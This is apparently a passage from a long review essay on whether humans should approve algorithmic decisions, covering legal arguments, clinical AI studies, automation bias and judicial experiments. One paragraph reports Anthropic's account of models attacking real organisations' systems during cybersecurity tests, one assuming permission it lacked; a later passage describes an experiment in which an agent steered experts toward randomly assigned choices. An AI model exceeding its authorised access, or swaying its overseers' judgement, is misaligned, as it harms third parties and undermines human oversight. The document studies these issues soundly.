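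This objection is more serious for some decisions than for others. If the rule is that income must be below €1,400 a month, there is one right answer and any variation is error. If the question is whether a patient has recovered enough to go home, reasonable clinicians may disagree. The insurer can learn from their disagreement that its criteria are unclear, then discuss them and choose an answer. A single model would apply one answer to everyone, possibly one that nobody chose.

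Reviewers who all see the same draft are not independent, which is a more damaging problem for the argument. Suppose each of the five employers adds a recruiter who must approve every rejection, and the recruiters go along with the model's mistakes 90% of the time. The chance that a good candidate is rejected everywhere falls from 20% to about 12%, which is still hundreds of times higher than 1 in 3,000. The argument is a good reason to want variety, but human approval adds little of it. The employers would do better to use different models, or to have recruiters judge a random sample of candidates without seeing the model's output.

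### A model more accurate than any reviewer

Imagine a benefits office has a model that gets 1 decision in 1,000 wrong. The office's best officer gets 20 in 1,000 wrong, and no officer can tell when the model has made a mistake. Should a person still approve each decision?

Catching errors is no longer a reason to leave the decision to a person, because an officer who overrides the model will usually replace a right answer with a wrong one. This holds only if nobody can spot the model's mistakes. If officers could recognise even one type of case in which they knew better, the office could send them those cases and leave the rest to the model. Some narrow tasks may already be close to the imagined one. KMWorld's *Humans in Loops, Flows and Dialogues* mentions research in which AI detected fake hotel reviews better alone than with a person in the loop.

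The thought experiment also assumes that someone can measure accuracy. Whether a claimant's income was below the limit has a right answer, but an auditor could not look up how long a prison sentence someone deserves, so it is unclear what it would mean for a model to be more accurate than a judge at sentencing. Huq would not use machines for morally charged judgments, or where there is no suitable outcome to predict. The evidence is unsettled even for predicting reoffending, which researchers have studied for years. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) find the research on AI in criminal justice so fragmented that it is hard to assess what is known.

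A claimant might still be owed a hearing before a person even if it would no longer make the decision more accurate. One reason, given by Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2019) in *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*, is that people who judge others should be open to judgment themselves, an idea they call role-reversibility. A juror can look at the defendant and think "that could have been me", which a model can't do. In *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice*, Henderson and Brennan-Marquez (2023) argue that this is a reason to keep some judgments human even if machines become better by every practical measure. They also argue that role-reversibility makes room for mercy, and that mercy can't be automated even in principle.

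In *Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges*, Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2023) accepts that human judges should be open to judgment, but thinks this matters because of what it achieves. AI judges, heposits, might achieve the same ends in other ways. Huq objects that nobody is, by definition, entitled to mercy, and that it is therefore a poor basis for a right.

In 100,000 benefit claims, the model would make 100 errors and officers as good as the best one would make 2,000, so having a person decide would mean 1,900 more wrong decisions. The dignity of a human decision about housing benefit does not seem to justify that many errors, particularly as some of the claimants affected would lose their homes. This is less obvious in a criminal trial. Crootof and colleagues regard a sentencing algorithm that predicts reoffending better than a judge as "an immense if", but think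 there might be good reason to keep the judge at the centre even then. Dignity gives no reason to have a person decide whether an air defence system shoots down an incoming missile, because a missile has no dignity to respect.

The argument from lawful authority remains fully valid in law, because the officer must decide as long as the statute assigns the decision to them. But the statute now causes 1,900 errors in every 100,000 claims, which gives the legislature a strong reason to change it.

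The danger of one repeated mistake also remains, though it is smaller. At 1 error in 1,000, ten million decisions would produce 10,000 errors, and if these had a common cause, they might all affect people with the same unusual kind of pension. Officers who can't recognise the mistakes won't find them by approving all ten million decisions. The office would have a better chance of finding them if it compared a sample of decisions with evidence that became available later. It would also need to keep some people who could decide claims themselves, in case the rules changed and the model got worse.

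Huq concludes that no argument justifies a general right to a human decision by the state, and proposes a right to "a well-calibrated machine decision" instead. "Well-calibrated" here covers due process, privacy and equality as well as the usual matching of confidence to accuracy. The proposal fits the thought experiment well. It is harder to apply to an ordinary claimant, who can tell whether anyone listened to them but cannot test a model.

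### Do oversight rules protect bad systems?

Green objects to rules that require human oversight of government algorithms. Of the 41 laws and policy documents Green examined, 20 restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, 14 stress that officials keep their discretion, and 7 call for "meaningful" human involvement. Green argues that people mostly can't do what these rules require of them, and that the rules nevertheless make faulty systems look safe enough to use.

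*Loomis* is Green's best example. The Wisconsin court worried that COMPAS might be inaccurate and biased, but it allowed judges to use the score because they were free to disregard it. It then upheld Loomis's sentence because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that this reasoning is circular. There is no reason to use a score that never changes a sentence. If the score does change sentences, the court should have asked whether it was good enough to do so, and a judge's freedom to ignore it doesn't show that it was.

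Green similarly argues that if an agency trusts its model only because staff will often override it, the agency should improve the model or stop using it.

Better reviewers would solve only part of the problem. If police officers caught every false match made by a facial recognition system, the system would no longer lead to mistaken arrests. But people who object to being watched in public would still object, and the police would find it easier to dismiss their objections.

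Green therefore wants to move the main check to an earlier point, before an agency starts to use an algorithm. The agency would have to justify in writing why it should use the algorithm at all and show evidence that people can oversee it. The public or an elected body would then have to approve. Some uses would be banned. For others, the answer would depend on how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is:

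| | Untrustworthy algorithm | Trustworthy algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| **Little need for discretion** | A person decides, unless tests show that the algorithm helps | The algorithm mostly decides |
| **Great need for discretion** | A person decides alone | A person decides, unless tests show that the algorithm helps |

This is a strong argument against treating a reviewer as a remedy for a bad model. Green's claim that oversight rules keep bad systems in use is harder to assess. The court rulings and official statements Green quotes show that officials defended their systems by pointing to human oversight, but not that the agencies would have given up the systems without it.

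After a class action, Michigan agreed to involve a person in every finding of fraud. If the state would have kept MIDAS running anyway, the reviewers probably spared some people a false accusation. But if it would have scrapped MIDAS without the agreement, Green is right, and people went on facing accusations from a process that had been wrong 44% of the time even with a reviewer.

### What else a reviewer might be for

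Most of the evidence behind Green's first flaw concerns people who are supposed to correct an algorithm. Crootof and colleagues identify nine roles that a person in the loop might play, and correcting errors is only one of them. In the insurer's case, they might look like this:

| Role | What the clinician does | What the clinician needs |
|---|---|---|
| Corrective | Finds and fixes errors in the draft | The patient's file and the power to change the result |
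| Resilience | Takes over or stops the model when it fails | A way to stop it and the skill to do without it |
| Justificatory | Gives the patient reasons | An understanding of how the model reached its output |
| Dignitary | Treats the patient as a person | Contact with the patient |
| Accountability | Answers for the decision | Power, information, judgement and time, if the blame is to be fair |
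| Stand-in | Shows that someone has done something about AI | Only to be there |
| Friction | Slows the process down | Permission to be slow |
| "Warm body" | Keeps a job | Only to be there |
| Interface | Passes information between the patient and the model | The ability to explain each to the other |

This answers part of Green's argument, because evidence that reviewers are poor at correcting models doesn't show that reviewers are useless. A clinician who rarely finds an error in a draft may still be good at explaining a refusal to a frightened patient, and requiring a person's approval may stop an insurer from refusing 5,000 requests in an afternoon.

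Leaving the final decision to a person doesn't answer the objection that human reviewers make bad systems seem respectable. Crootof and colleagues acknowledge Green's point that this can happen whatever role the reviewer is meant to play. They also suspect that many people in the loop today are stand-ins.

Their own criticism of lawmakers is similar to Green's. They describe a "MABA-MABA trap", named after old lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". Lawmakers who fall into it see that an algorithm lacks some human ability, add a human, and expect to get the strengths of both. But the combination creates new problems, including the lapses of attention that Bainbridge described.

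Some roles given to human reviewers also hide others. Professionals who want to keep their jobs have an interest in arguing that only they can catch the machine's errors. Just Tech reports that unions see human-in-the-loop laws, such as Washington's, as vital protection against job losses. Protecting jobs is a legitimate aim, and a physician's review may well help patients too. But when an argument about jobs is presented as one about safety, lawmakers may overlook another way to reduce errors, which is to require more accurate models.

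Crootof and colleagues recommend that lawmakers specify which role the person should play, or at least require organisations to do so. An insurer that wants its clinicians to correct drafts would then have to give them the patient's file and time to read it. One that wants them to hear from patients would have to let them phone patients before they sign.

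## What models get wrong when a decision depends on context

A clinician who phones the patient before signing may learn something that nobody wrote in the file. People often have this in mind when they say that AI "lacks context" and that a person should therefore decide. But they use the word for at least four different things, and better technology would cure only some of them. For the patient whose rehabilitation facility has asked for ten more days, they might look like this:

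| What "context" means | Example | What the model lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Facts that are not in the file | The patient lives alone on the fourth floor, and the lift is broken | Information, and sometimes the ability to notice the gap |
| Unwritten local practice | Staff know that home nursing in the patient's town takes two weeks to arrange | Information |
| A case that deserves an exception | The policy covers 30 days, and the patient needs 32 | Authority, and perhaps ability |
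| A conflict between values | The money for the extra days would pay for home visits to several other patients | Authority |

Information here means the facts the model needs to make a good decision. Ability is the skill to use those facts, including noticing when one is missing. Authority is the right to make the decision, which someone has to grant. An insurer can add information to the file, and a provider can improve the model's ability, but neither change gives the model authority.

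### Facts that are not in the file

A model gives worse answers when facts are withheld, as a doctor would. *MedClarify* (2026) removed one category of information at a time from written medical cases, such as the symptoms or the laboratory results, and found that the model's diagnoses became less accurate. It matters more whether the model detects that information is missing and requests it.

*Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning* (Braitsch, Schmalbrock et al., 2026) tested 32 models on 20 difficult cases of blood cancer. Each case ran over three rounds, from the first appointment to the choice of long-term treatment. The model saw a short description of the patient and had to request everything else, such as a scan or a genetic test, one item at a time. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 68% overall for its diagnoses, reasoning and treatment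 plans, and the average was 56%. The models obtained about 57% of the available information in each of the first two rounds but only 26% in the third, and often did not request genetic results that they needed to choose a treatment. Models that gathered more information tended to score higher, with a correlation of 0.69.

The correlation between questions and scores does not prove that asking more questions would have raised the scores, since a more capable model may be better at both asking questions and diagnosing. The results also don't include a score for blood cancer specialists on the same cases, so 68% may be a better result than it sounds. Still, a lack of medical knowledge seems unlikely to explain the errors. Where the models showed their full reasoning, 91% of it met a standard for high-quality clinical reasoning. They reasoned well from the facts they had, but stopped looking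 for more too early and then struggled to revise their conclusions. About two-thirds of the diagnoses that were wrong or incomplete in the first round were still wrong or incomplete in the third.

A bigger model does not necessarily ask more questions. In *The Dialogue That Heals* (2025), DeepSeek-V3 diagnosed patients no more accurately than a model about one-eightieth its size, mainly because it asked fewer questions.

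Missing information is hardest to notice when it looks like a reassuring fact. A patient whose headache came on within seconds may not mention this, perhaps because nobody asked, and the file may then look like that of someone with an ordinary headache. *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (2026) calls interpreting such gaps "reasoning from silence". It reports that models given a complete history reached the right diagnosis 97.5% of the time. In 1,000 simulated headache consultations, however, models did not become more cautious as the histories became sparser.

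Letting a model ask for more information doesn't solve the problem. In *Decide, Ask, or Defer*, Yang and Wu (2026) gave three models the same 200 patient records, some complete and some incomplete, made from 50 synthetic cases. For each record, the model could give a diagnosis, ask for one more fact or defer to a clinician. The models did not all choose the same action for 137 of the records. Qwen 3.8 asked most often, including for half of the complete records, though it had no way to tell that they were complete. It diagnosed correctly 44% of the time when given facts it had chosen and 38% of the time when given facts the researchers had picked at random, a difference that could be due to chance.

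Nobody had established which records needed a question, so the experiment cannot show which model behaved best. But an insurer that switched models would also change how often its cases reached a clinician, probably without realising it.

Doctors may be better than models at finding out what they need to know. In a small test described in *A Multi-AI Agent Framework for Interactive Neurosurgical Education and Evaluation*, ten trainee neurosurgeons answered correctly 70% of the time when they had to question a simulated patient, compared with 28% for GPT-4o. On multiple-choice questions, GPT-4o did about as well as the trainees. The gap has probably narrowed since GPT-4o's release in 2024. In the blood cancer study, newer models scored higher than older ones.

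Even a model that has the relevant fact may discount it. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The instructions said the models were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. In July, the company had suggested that the models attacked real targets because they mistook them for simulated ones. It now thinks their reasoning was biased towards that conclusion despite considerable evidence against it. Separate copies of one model were much more likely to identify a system as real when Anthropic showed them the same pieces of evidence without the task history.

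More information might not have prevented this. Stronger hints that the system was real barely changed what that model did, and only unambiguous evidence stopped it. Another model recognised that its target was real but wrongly assumed that it had permission to attack. Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use and found it less often in newer models. An insurer's agent could make a milder version of the same mistake if a note about a fall arrived when it had nearly finished drafting a refusal.

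### Unwritten local practice

Suppose a guideline says that every patient with a certain heart murmur should see a cardiologist. Staff at a rural clinic know that the cardiologist comes every other Tuesday and sees eight people, so they save the places for patients who can't wait. A model that refers everyone with the murmur follows the guideline correctly but will fill the cardiologist's list for months. Sebin and Karaman Sebin (2026), in *From model failure to system harm*, warn that even a technically correct recommendation can cause harm if it overwhelms referral capacity. They want each hospital to evaluate a model under its own conditions, including staffing and capacity, as well as relying on tests from elsewhere.

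The model lacks information here, and the clinic can supply much of it by writing down the rule about the eight places. Published tests show little about how models cope without such help. *Benchmarking large language models and clinicians using locally generated primary healthcare vignettes* compares models with clinicians on cases written for primary care in Kenya, which are more realistic than American exam questions. But a case that states a local custom can't test how a model copes when the custom is unwritten. The researchers also acknowledge that written cases cannot reproduce a physical examination, the back and forth of taking a history, or time pressure.

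Staff can't write down everything they know, partly because they don't notice that they know some of it. A reviewer who has worked at the clinic for ten years can therefore contribute knowledge that a reviewer in another city lacks. But some customs survive only because nobody has written them down. If an insurer's clinicians habitually distrust requests from one facility, a model with no information about this habit may treat the facility's patients more fairly than the clinicians do.

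### When everything is in the text

Models do much better when everyone has the same written facts to work from. Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, gave OpenAI's o1 and two experienced doctors the records of 76 real patients from a Boston emergency department. Two other doctors graded the diagnoses and could rarely tell which came from a model. The figures below are the shares of cases in which each found the exact diagnosis or one very close to it:

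| Point in the patient's visit | o1 | First doctor | Second doctor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage on arrival | 67% | 55% | 50% |
| Assessment by an emergency doctor | 72% | 62% | 53% |
| Admission to a ward or intensive care | 82% | 79% | 70% |

The model's lead was largest at triage, when the record was shortest. The doctors lacked the same facts as the model, and neither could ask for more, so this result does not necessarily contradict the finding that models cope badly with missing facts. According to *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (2024), an earlier version of the paper, the triage record contained a nurse's note, the main complaint, vital signs and a few other details. A nurse had therefore already questioned the patient and decided what to record.

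Brodeur and colleagues stress that they tested the model only on text, whereas a doctor at the bedside can also see how distressed a patient is. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model*, AI professor Gustavo Carneiro pointed out that the task was to offer a second opinion, and that nobody in the study was managing patients in real time.

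Other comparisons on written cases also favour the models. *Augmentation or erosion* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews a trial in which GPT-4 scored 92% on diagnostic cases and doctors working without it scored 74%. *Performance evaluation of large language models in the diagnosis* used 154 real emergency cases from a Chinese hospital. DeepSeek-V3 scored 90% for its main diagnoses, and junior doctors scored 77.5%. Both models are now old, and their successors are considerably better.

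*Discrepancy between medical knowledge and clinical reasoning* describes an exam in prenatal diagnosis on which the models matched or surpassed a mid-career doctor overall. On questions that required combining a patient's history with test results, however, even the best model scored up to 25 percentage points below the chief physician. The questions included all the necessary facts, so the gap was one of ability, but a comparison with a single chief physician is weak evidence.

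Sánchez hypothesizes that doctors have an advantage over models in considering what the text leaves out, such as a patient's goals and home life. No direct comparison has established this, so it is too early to conclude that doctors should concentrate on those things.

### Exceptions to the rule

Someone can know every relevant fact and still have to choose whether to follow the rule. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2026) repeated an experiment in which Spamann and Klöhn had asked 31 US federal judges to decide an appeal in a war crimes case. The experimenters varied whether an earlier decision supported upholding or overturning the conviction. They also varied whether the defendant was remorseful and had worked for reconciliation, or was unrepentant and had mocked the court. The defendant's character was meant to be legally irrelevant.

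GPT-4o decided the case 100 times, 25 for each combination. It tended to follow the precedent and ignored sympathy, while the judges did roughly the reverse. They differed most when the defendant was sympathetic and the precedent supported conviction. GPT-4o upheld the conviction all 25 times, while the judges upheld it about 40% of the time.

GPT-4o could describe the other way of judging. When Posner and Saran asked it how five fictional judges with different philosophies would decide the case, it predicted that two would overturn the conviction. But when they told it to adopt each philosophy, it upheld the conviction every time. Telling it to consider sympathy did not help either, because it mentioned the man's work for reconciliation and then disregarded it. Sympathy affected its answer only when they asked it to assess the trial court's ruling as a legal scholar, and then, oddly, it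 was more willing to uphold the conviction of the sympathetic man. Posner and Saran reran the original experiment with different settings and several newer models, and in 12 of 14 reruns the model's decisions were closer to law students' than to judges'.

None of the judges mentioned sympathy in their written reasons, which suggests one explanation. A model that learns from court opinions learns the official account of judging, in which judges simply apply the law.

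Posner and Saran report that many readers took GPT-4o to be the better judge. They disagree, because law students in an earlier experiment had made decisions similar to GPT-4o's, and few people think students judge better than professionals. Their argument assumes that experience led the judges to better decisions in this case, which nobody can check. Some of the judges' results look more like random variation than mercy. They upheld the sympathetic man's conviction more often when the precedent favoured overturning it, and three judges reached decisions that contradicted their own reasons. The 31 judges were split across four versions of the case, so only about eight decided each one.

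A follow-up, *Silicon Formalism* (Posner and Saran, 2026), gave GPT-5 a more ordinary dispute that 61 federal judges had decided. A woman had been badly injured in a car accident, and the judges had to choose whether Kansas or Nebraska law applied. Under Nebraska law, she would receive $750,000 for pain and other non-economic harm, but Kansas capped such awards at $250,000. GPT-5 chose the legally correct state in all 200 runs, and Gemini 3 Pro was also right every time. The judges were right 52% of the time.

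This time the judges avoided the cap but did not favour the more sympathetic party. Kansas law, which imposed the cap, was the correct choice for 46% of them, but only 31% applied it. The shortfall was 8 percentage points under a fixed rule for choosing which state's law applied and 17 points under a more flexible test. Posner and Saran suggest that some judges were trying to do justice to a badly injured woman. They also doubt that every departure was an error, because the flexible test arguably allowed either answer.

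The models had all the facts in these experiments. They also had some ability to make exceptions, since GPT-4o could predict how a more lenient judge would rule and some of the less advanced models avoided the cap. But Posner and Saran could not get GPT-4o to make exceptions on request, and neither experiment tested whether a model can tell a deserving exception from an undeserving one.

Even a model that could do this would need authority. The Kansas Supreme Court struck down the cap in 2019, after the judges took part in the experiment. The court had the power to do so and gave its reasons in public, whereas most of those judges did not mention how much the cap would cost the woman.

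The same problem would arise if a patient needed 32 days and the insurer's policy covered 30. A clinician who grants two more days makes one exception, but a model that grants them to every similar patient has in effect changed the policy without anyone at the insurer deciding to. The insurer could solve this by letting the model add up to three days for stated reasons, if the law and the insurance contract permit it.

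### Conflicts between values

The damages cap is a compromise between values. It leaves some victims without full compensation, but its defenders argue that juries tend to award too much when a harm is hard to value. Two people could agree on every fact about the accident and still disagree about the cap. A model may be able to explain both positions better than most judges, but nobody could check the compromise it proposed for accuracy, just as nobody can check whether a prison sentence is the correct length.

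Human decision-makers do not always have the authority to settle such conflicts either. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran discuss a study of bail in New York, in which Kleinberg and colleagues found that replacing judges with a statistical model could reduce jailing by 41.9% without increasing crime. The law told judges to consider only the risk that a defendant would flee, but many also considered public safety and the seriousness of the crime. One could see them as sensibly softening a badly drafted law, or as overruling a choice that belonged to the legislature.

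People can settle some conflicts between values in advance rather than case by case. A legislature can decide in public which risks justify jail and leave others to apply its decision. A model could do some of that work. Posner and Saran imagine AI deciding low-stakes disputes, subject to review by human judges, where the rules apply mechanically and society agrees that they should. They would leave ultimate control with the judges because that agreement can break down.

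### Access to facts and standing to decide

Weak reasoning is becoming a less convincing reason for a person to decide. In the car accident case, GPT-4.1 followed the law in only half of its runs, while GPT-5 followed it in all of them. Future models will probably also get better at asking questions, and agents can already request records themselves. But models will still depend on someone to tell them that the lift is broken, and on someone with the authority to say that the insurer should pay for 32 days.

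An organisation that justifies human approval by pointing to context should therefore check whether its reviewers can learn things the model can't, and whether they are allowed to make exceptions. The insurer's clinician may be able to do neither if the job is to read the same file as the model and apply the same 30-day limit. A nurse at the facility may know about the lift but have no part in the decision, and the manager who could waive the limit may never see the case. The insurer would then learn more by phoning the nurse than by asking the clinician to sign, and could do more for the patient by passing the request to the manager.

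## Whether human reviewers catch errors and judge independently

A clinician who has the right facts and the power to change a decision must still notice when the model's draft is wrong and trust their own judgment enough to reject it. Researchers have tested whether people can do this, and the results are mostly discouraging, though more mixed than critics of human approval sometimes suggest.

How researchers test reviewers' judgment depends on the decision. When a question has a right answer, such as whether a heart sound is normal, researchers can show reviewers some wrong outputs and count how many they correct. They can't count errors when there is no single right answer, such as when reviewers decide how much weight to give a patient's wish to stay another week. Researchers can instead have the model present arguments for one option to half of the reviewers and for the opposite option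 to the other half. If reviewers in both groups choose the option the model argued for, the model's output is influencing the decisions more than the reviewers' own judgment is, however carefully they read.

### A machine that gets worse

Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, asked 48 people to classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal with an AI's help. They call the participants physicians, though 18 were final-year medical students, 19 were doctors in training and only 11 were experienced doctors. They told all the participants that the AI had been right 96% of the time in its developers' tests.

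They then made the AI fail increasingly often. It was right about nine of the first ten sounds, six of the next ten, five of the ten after that and none of the last ten. For the last ten, the sound and its picture on the screen also came from different recordings, as an extra hint that something was wrong.

The participants' accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last, where the AI was always wrong. Because there were only two possible answers, this means they overrode 58% of the AI's errors in the last block and accepted 42%. Random guessing would have been right half the time.

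The first block also weakens the case for human approval. Participants scored 81%, but the AI alone would have scored 90%, so they would have done better to accept all its answers. They must have overridden about 10% of its correct answers if they missed all its errors, and about 21% if they caught them all. Participants therefore overrode the AI too often when it was accurate and too rarely when it was not. Telling them to be more sceptical would have helped in the last block but probably made their results in the first worse.

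After the experiment, only six of the 48 participants reported that the AI had become less reliable, and only 18 did so even when the researchers asked directly about changes. Yet the participants had overridden many of its wrong answers. Correcting a single output is evidently easier than noticing that the system has become less reliable. A clinician at the insurer who corrects three drafts in one day may think of them as three odd cases and never tell anyone.

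Half of the participants had to give their own answer before they saw the AI's, and could then revise it. This didn't help here, though many researchers have proposed it as a remedy for automation bias, on the theory that people will defend a view they have already formed. The two groups did about equally well overall, but in the last block those who answered first scored 52%, against 65% for the others. Each group had only 24 people, so that gap may exaggerate any real disadvantage of answering first.

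This group's first answers, given before they saw the AI's output, were about as accurate at the end of the experiment as at the beginning. In the last three blocks, their first answers were more accurate than the ones they gave after seeing the output, so they must have changed right answers to wrong ones. They heard the same mismatched recordings both times, which suggests that the mismatch alone did not cause the fall in accuracy, although it may have made them easier to sway.

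Schlicker and colleagues' tentative explanation is that participants' confidence in their own answers fell faster than their trust in the AI, so they may have doubted themselves when they disagreed with it.

This would have been quite reasonable if the AI had been as good as advertised. Suppose a doctor is right 75% of the time, the AI is right 96% of the time, and their errors are unrelated. With two possible answers, they disagree only when exactly one of them is wrong. The chance that the AI is the one that is right is

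(0.96 × 0.25) ÷ (0.96 × 0.25 + 0.04 × 0.75) ≈ 0.89

So the doctor should give way in almost nine disagreements out of ten. On this reading, the participants' error was to keep believing the 96% figure after the evidence contradicted it. They had little chance to notice it because nobody told them which of their answers were correct. Most reviewers don't get this feedback either. The insurer's clinician, for example, rarely learns what happened to a patient after refusing them ten extra days.

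The exact figures won't carry over to the insurer. The AI in this experiment gave a one-word verdict rather than a page of reasons. The participants had only a recording and a few details, and couldn't examine a patient. The accuracy of AI systems in use seldom falls to 0%, and a subtler failure would presumably be harder to notice. On the other hand, the participants were under no time pressure and had no other tasks.

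### Bad advice in sixteen Kenyan clinics

Laboratory experiments leave out most of the conditions of a working clinic. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) examined a generative model that clinicians used with real patients. Penda Health, a company that runs outpatient clinics in and around Nairobi, had added a button to its electronic records. Clinicians could press it to send their notes from a visit, without the patient's identity, to GPT-4o. The model returned comments, which they were free to ignore. Most of the clinicians were clinical officers, who are licensed to diagnose and prescribe but are not doctors.

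Between July and September 2024, clinicians used the tool in 47% of 78,366 consultations. A panel of physicians later reviewed 1,469 records and found that most of the advice was good and that it agreed with local guidelines in 99% of cases. Some mistakes would be obvious to anyone at the clinic. For example, the model expanded "FGC", a clinician's shorthand for "fair general condition", to "female genital circumcision".

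In 115 records, however, the panel thought that some of the advice could harm the patient, most often because it recommended an unsuitable medicine. The clinicians appeared to have followed this advice fully in 25 cases, partly in 42 and not at all in 48, so at least some of it reached the final notes in 67 cases (58%). A follow-up found that no patient had come to harm as a result.

These 67 records have to be weighed against the mistakes the clinicians made on their own. The panel had safety concerns about 547 of the notes as they stood before the model commented on them. In 118 records, the advice removed or reduced an existing risk. For example, one child had a cough and abdominal pain, and the clinician had not considered a bowel problem. The model's advice pointed out a history of soiling, and the clinician examined the child again and started treatment for it.

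By a simple count, the tool made more records safer than it made dangerous. That count gives every risk equal weight, although 78 of the 115 harmful recommendations raised only minor concerns.

The clinicians followed more than half of the harmful recommendations, at least in part, but the advice reduced the risk in only about a fifth of the notes that had worried the panel. In 62% of the consultations, they changed nothing. Agweyu and colleagues are concerned by this asymmetry. It doesn't look like simple deference, since clinicians who deferred to the model would have taken the good advice too.

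Part of the asymmetry may come from how the panel counted. If a clinician already meant to prescribe an unnecessary antibiotic and the model also recommended it, the antibiotic would appear in the final notes even though the model hadn't changed the clinician's mind. The study had no comparison group of clinicians without the tool, so nobody can say how many of the 67 cases were like this.

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom et al., 2025), by a team from Penda and OpenAI, describes a later trial that did have a comparison group. The trial covered almost 40,000 visits to 15 of Penda's clinics and tested a new version of the tool, which read the notes automatically and alerted the clinician when it detected a likely mistake. Clinicians who had the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those who didn't. Patients in the two groups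 did not differ significantly in whether they reported feeling better.

This is good evidence that a clinician with a model can do better than a clinician alone. It is weaker evidence that clinicians catch a model's mistakes, because they could have gained a lot from its good advice while still following some of its bad advice. Penda also had the model check the clinician's work, whereas the insurer has the clinician check the model's. If the insurer's clinician misses an error, the patient is left with the model's judgement rather than the clinician's own, as would happen after a missed alert at Penda.

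### When a person makes the machine worse

In the first block of the heart sound experiment, people with an AI did worse than the AI alone, which fits a wider pattern. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments. On average, people who worked with an AI did better than people alone but worse than whichever of the two was better by itself. The losses were in tasks that involved making decisions, while the combination tended to do better in tasks that involved creating something, such as writing a text.

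Within that average, adding the AI tended to help when the people were better at the task, but adding the people tended to hurt when the AI was better. This is plausibly because a reviewer has to decide each time whose answer to use, and someone who is worse at the task is usually worse at that decision too. Most of these experiments used older systems that produced predictions or classifications, so they are only a guide to what might happen with generative models.

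The heart sound experiment fits this pattern only in part. In the later blocks, people were better than the AI, so combining the two should have improved performance. Instead, participants did worse with the AI's answers than without them. In most experiments the AI's quality stays the same, and perhaps people adjust better to an AI that is consistently mediocre than to one that used to be excellent.

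Other evidence suggests that some doctors were hardly swayed by a model's answers. In the trial reported in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024), by Goh and colleagues, GPT-4 alone scored 92% on diagnostic cases, unaided doctors scored 74%, and doctors who could consult GPT-4 as they worked scored 76%. The doctors with access to GPT-4 would have scored far higher if they had copied its answers.

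These doctors had the opposite problem to automation bias, though it could harm a patient just as much. They had to decide what to ask GPT-4 and wrote the final answer themselves, whereas the insurer's clinician receives a finished draft and has to take an extra step to disagree with it. That difference may matter more than any difference between the people, but the two experiments varied in too many other ways to establish this.

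### Does experience protect a reviewer?

Experts can also be prone to automation bias, although organisations often respond to worries about it by promising an expert reviewer. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch et al., 2023), 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they were told came from an AI, some of which were deliberately wrong. The least experienced radiologists gave the right rating about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82% and 46%.

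When the suggestion was wrong, the most experienced radiologists were more than twice as likely as the beginners to get the right answer. But a wrong suggestion still cut the experienced radiologists' accuracy almost in half, even though they had done the task for years. These figures are rough because only five radiologists were in the most experienced group.

Other studies found less benefit from expertise. An older experiment described in The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, compared how 50 professional mammogram readers did with and without software that marked suspicious areas. The six most skilled readers found fewer of the difficult cancers when they had the software. They may have taken the absence of a mark as a sign that nothing was there, and so missed faint cancers they might otherwise have found, which would be an error of omission. Weaker readers would have missed those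 cancers anyway. In the heart sound experiment, experience made no difference.

Expertise may change how people work more reliably than it changes how often they are right. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Iqbal, 2026), 20 professionals used the same agent to do a data science test that a large American company gives to job applicants, and thought aloud as they worked. Those who handed more work to the agent finished more of the test but were also more likely to produce invalid solutions. The experts more often broke the task into parts and scrutinised the agent's output, so they finished less.

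With only 20 participants, the experiment was too small to show how large these effects are. But an employer who counted finished tasks would have rated the careful experts as the least productive participants. An insurer that gives experienced clinicians a time target, as Cigna did with its doctors, discourages the careful review it hired them to do.

### Judgement calls without a right answer

Many high-risk decisions also depend on choices that competent people would make differently. The insurer's clinician, for example, may have to judge recovery either by how far the patient walks or by how safely the patient can wash and dress. Neither choice is a mistake, but one may favour paying for the ten days and the other refusing.

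According to Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026), people usually assume that an expert who hands work to an agent still makes the decisions that matter. *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, a randomised trial published by Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin in October 2026, tested how far professionals make such decisions themselves. Fifty analysts trained in estimating cause and effect from data worked with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. They had to estimate how a fictional farming cooperative's advisory service affected farm productivity, then recommend either offering the service to every farm or closing it.

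There were five decisions, each with two defensible options:

| Decision | One option | The other option |
|---|---|---|
| What to measure | Crop yield per hectare | Yield for each dollar of operating costs |
| How to compare farms | Adjust for differences in their levels of productivity | Compare how productivity changed over time |
| Which farms to assess | All members | Only farms enrolled in the service |
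| How to weight farms | Equally | By how much they produce |
| What to recommend | Offer the service to all | Close it |

Without the analysts' knowledge, a coin toss determined which option the agent would favour for each analyst and each decision. According to a German trade report, KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), the agent had hidden instructions to make an honest case, leave the data unaltered and change its position if the evidence was clearly against it.

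On the first four decisions, the analysts chose the agent's option 86% of the time. A coin flip determined which option the agent preferred, so analysts who ignored it would have matched it about half the time. Many of them probably had no opinion of their own and adopted the agent's. In 77% of the decisions, the agent stated its preference before the analyst had taken a position, and in 39% the analyst neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. But the agent also influenced analysts who had already taken a position. They switched 60% of the time when the agent disagreed with them, 53 percentage points more often than when it agreed.

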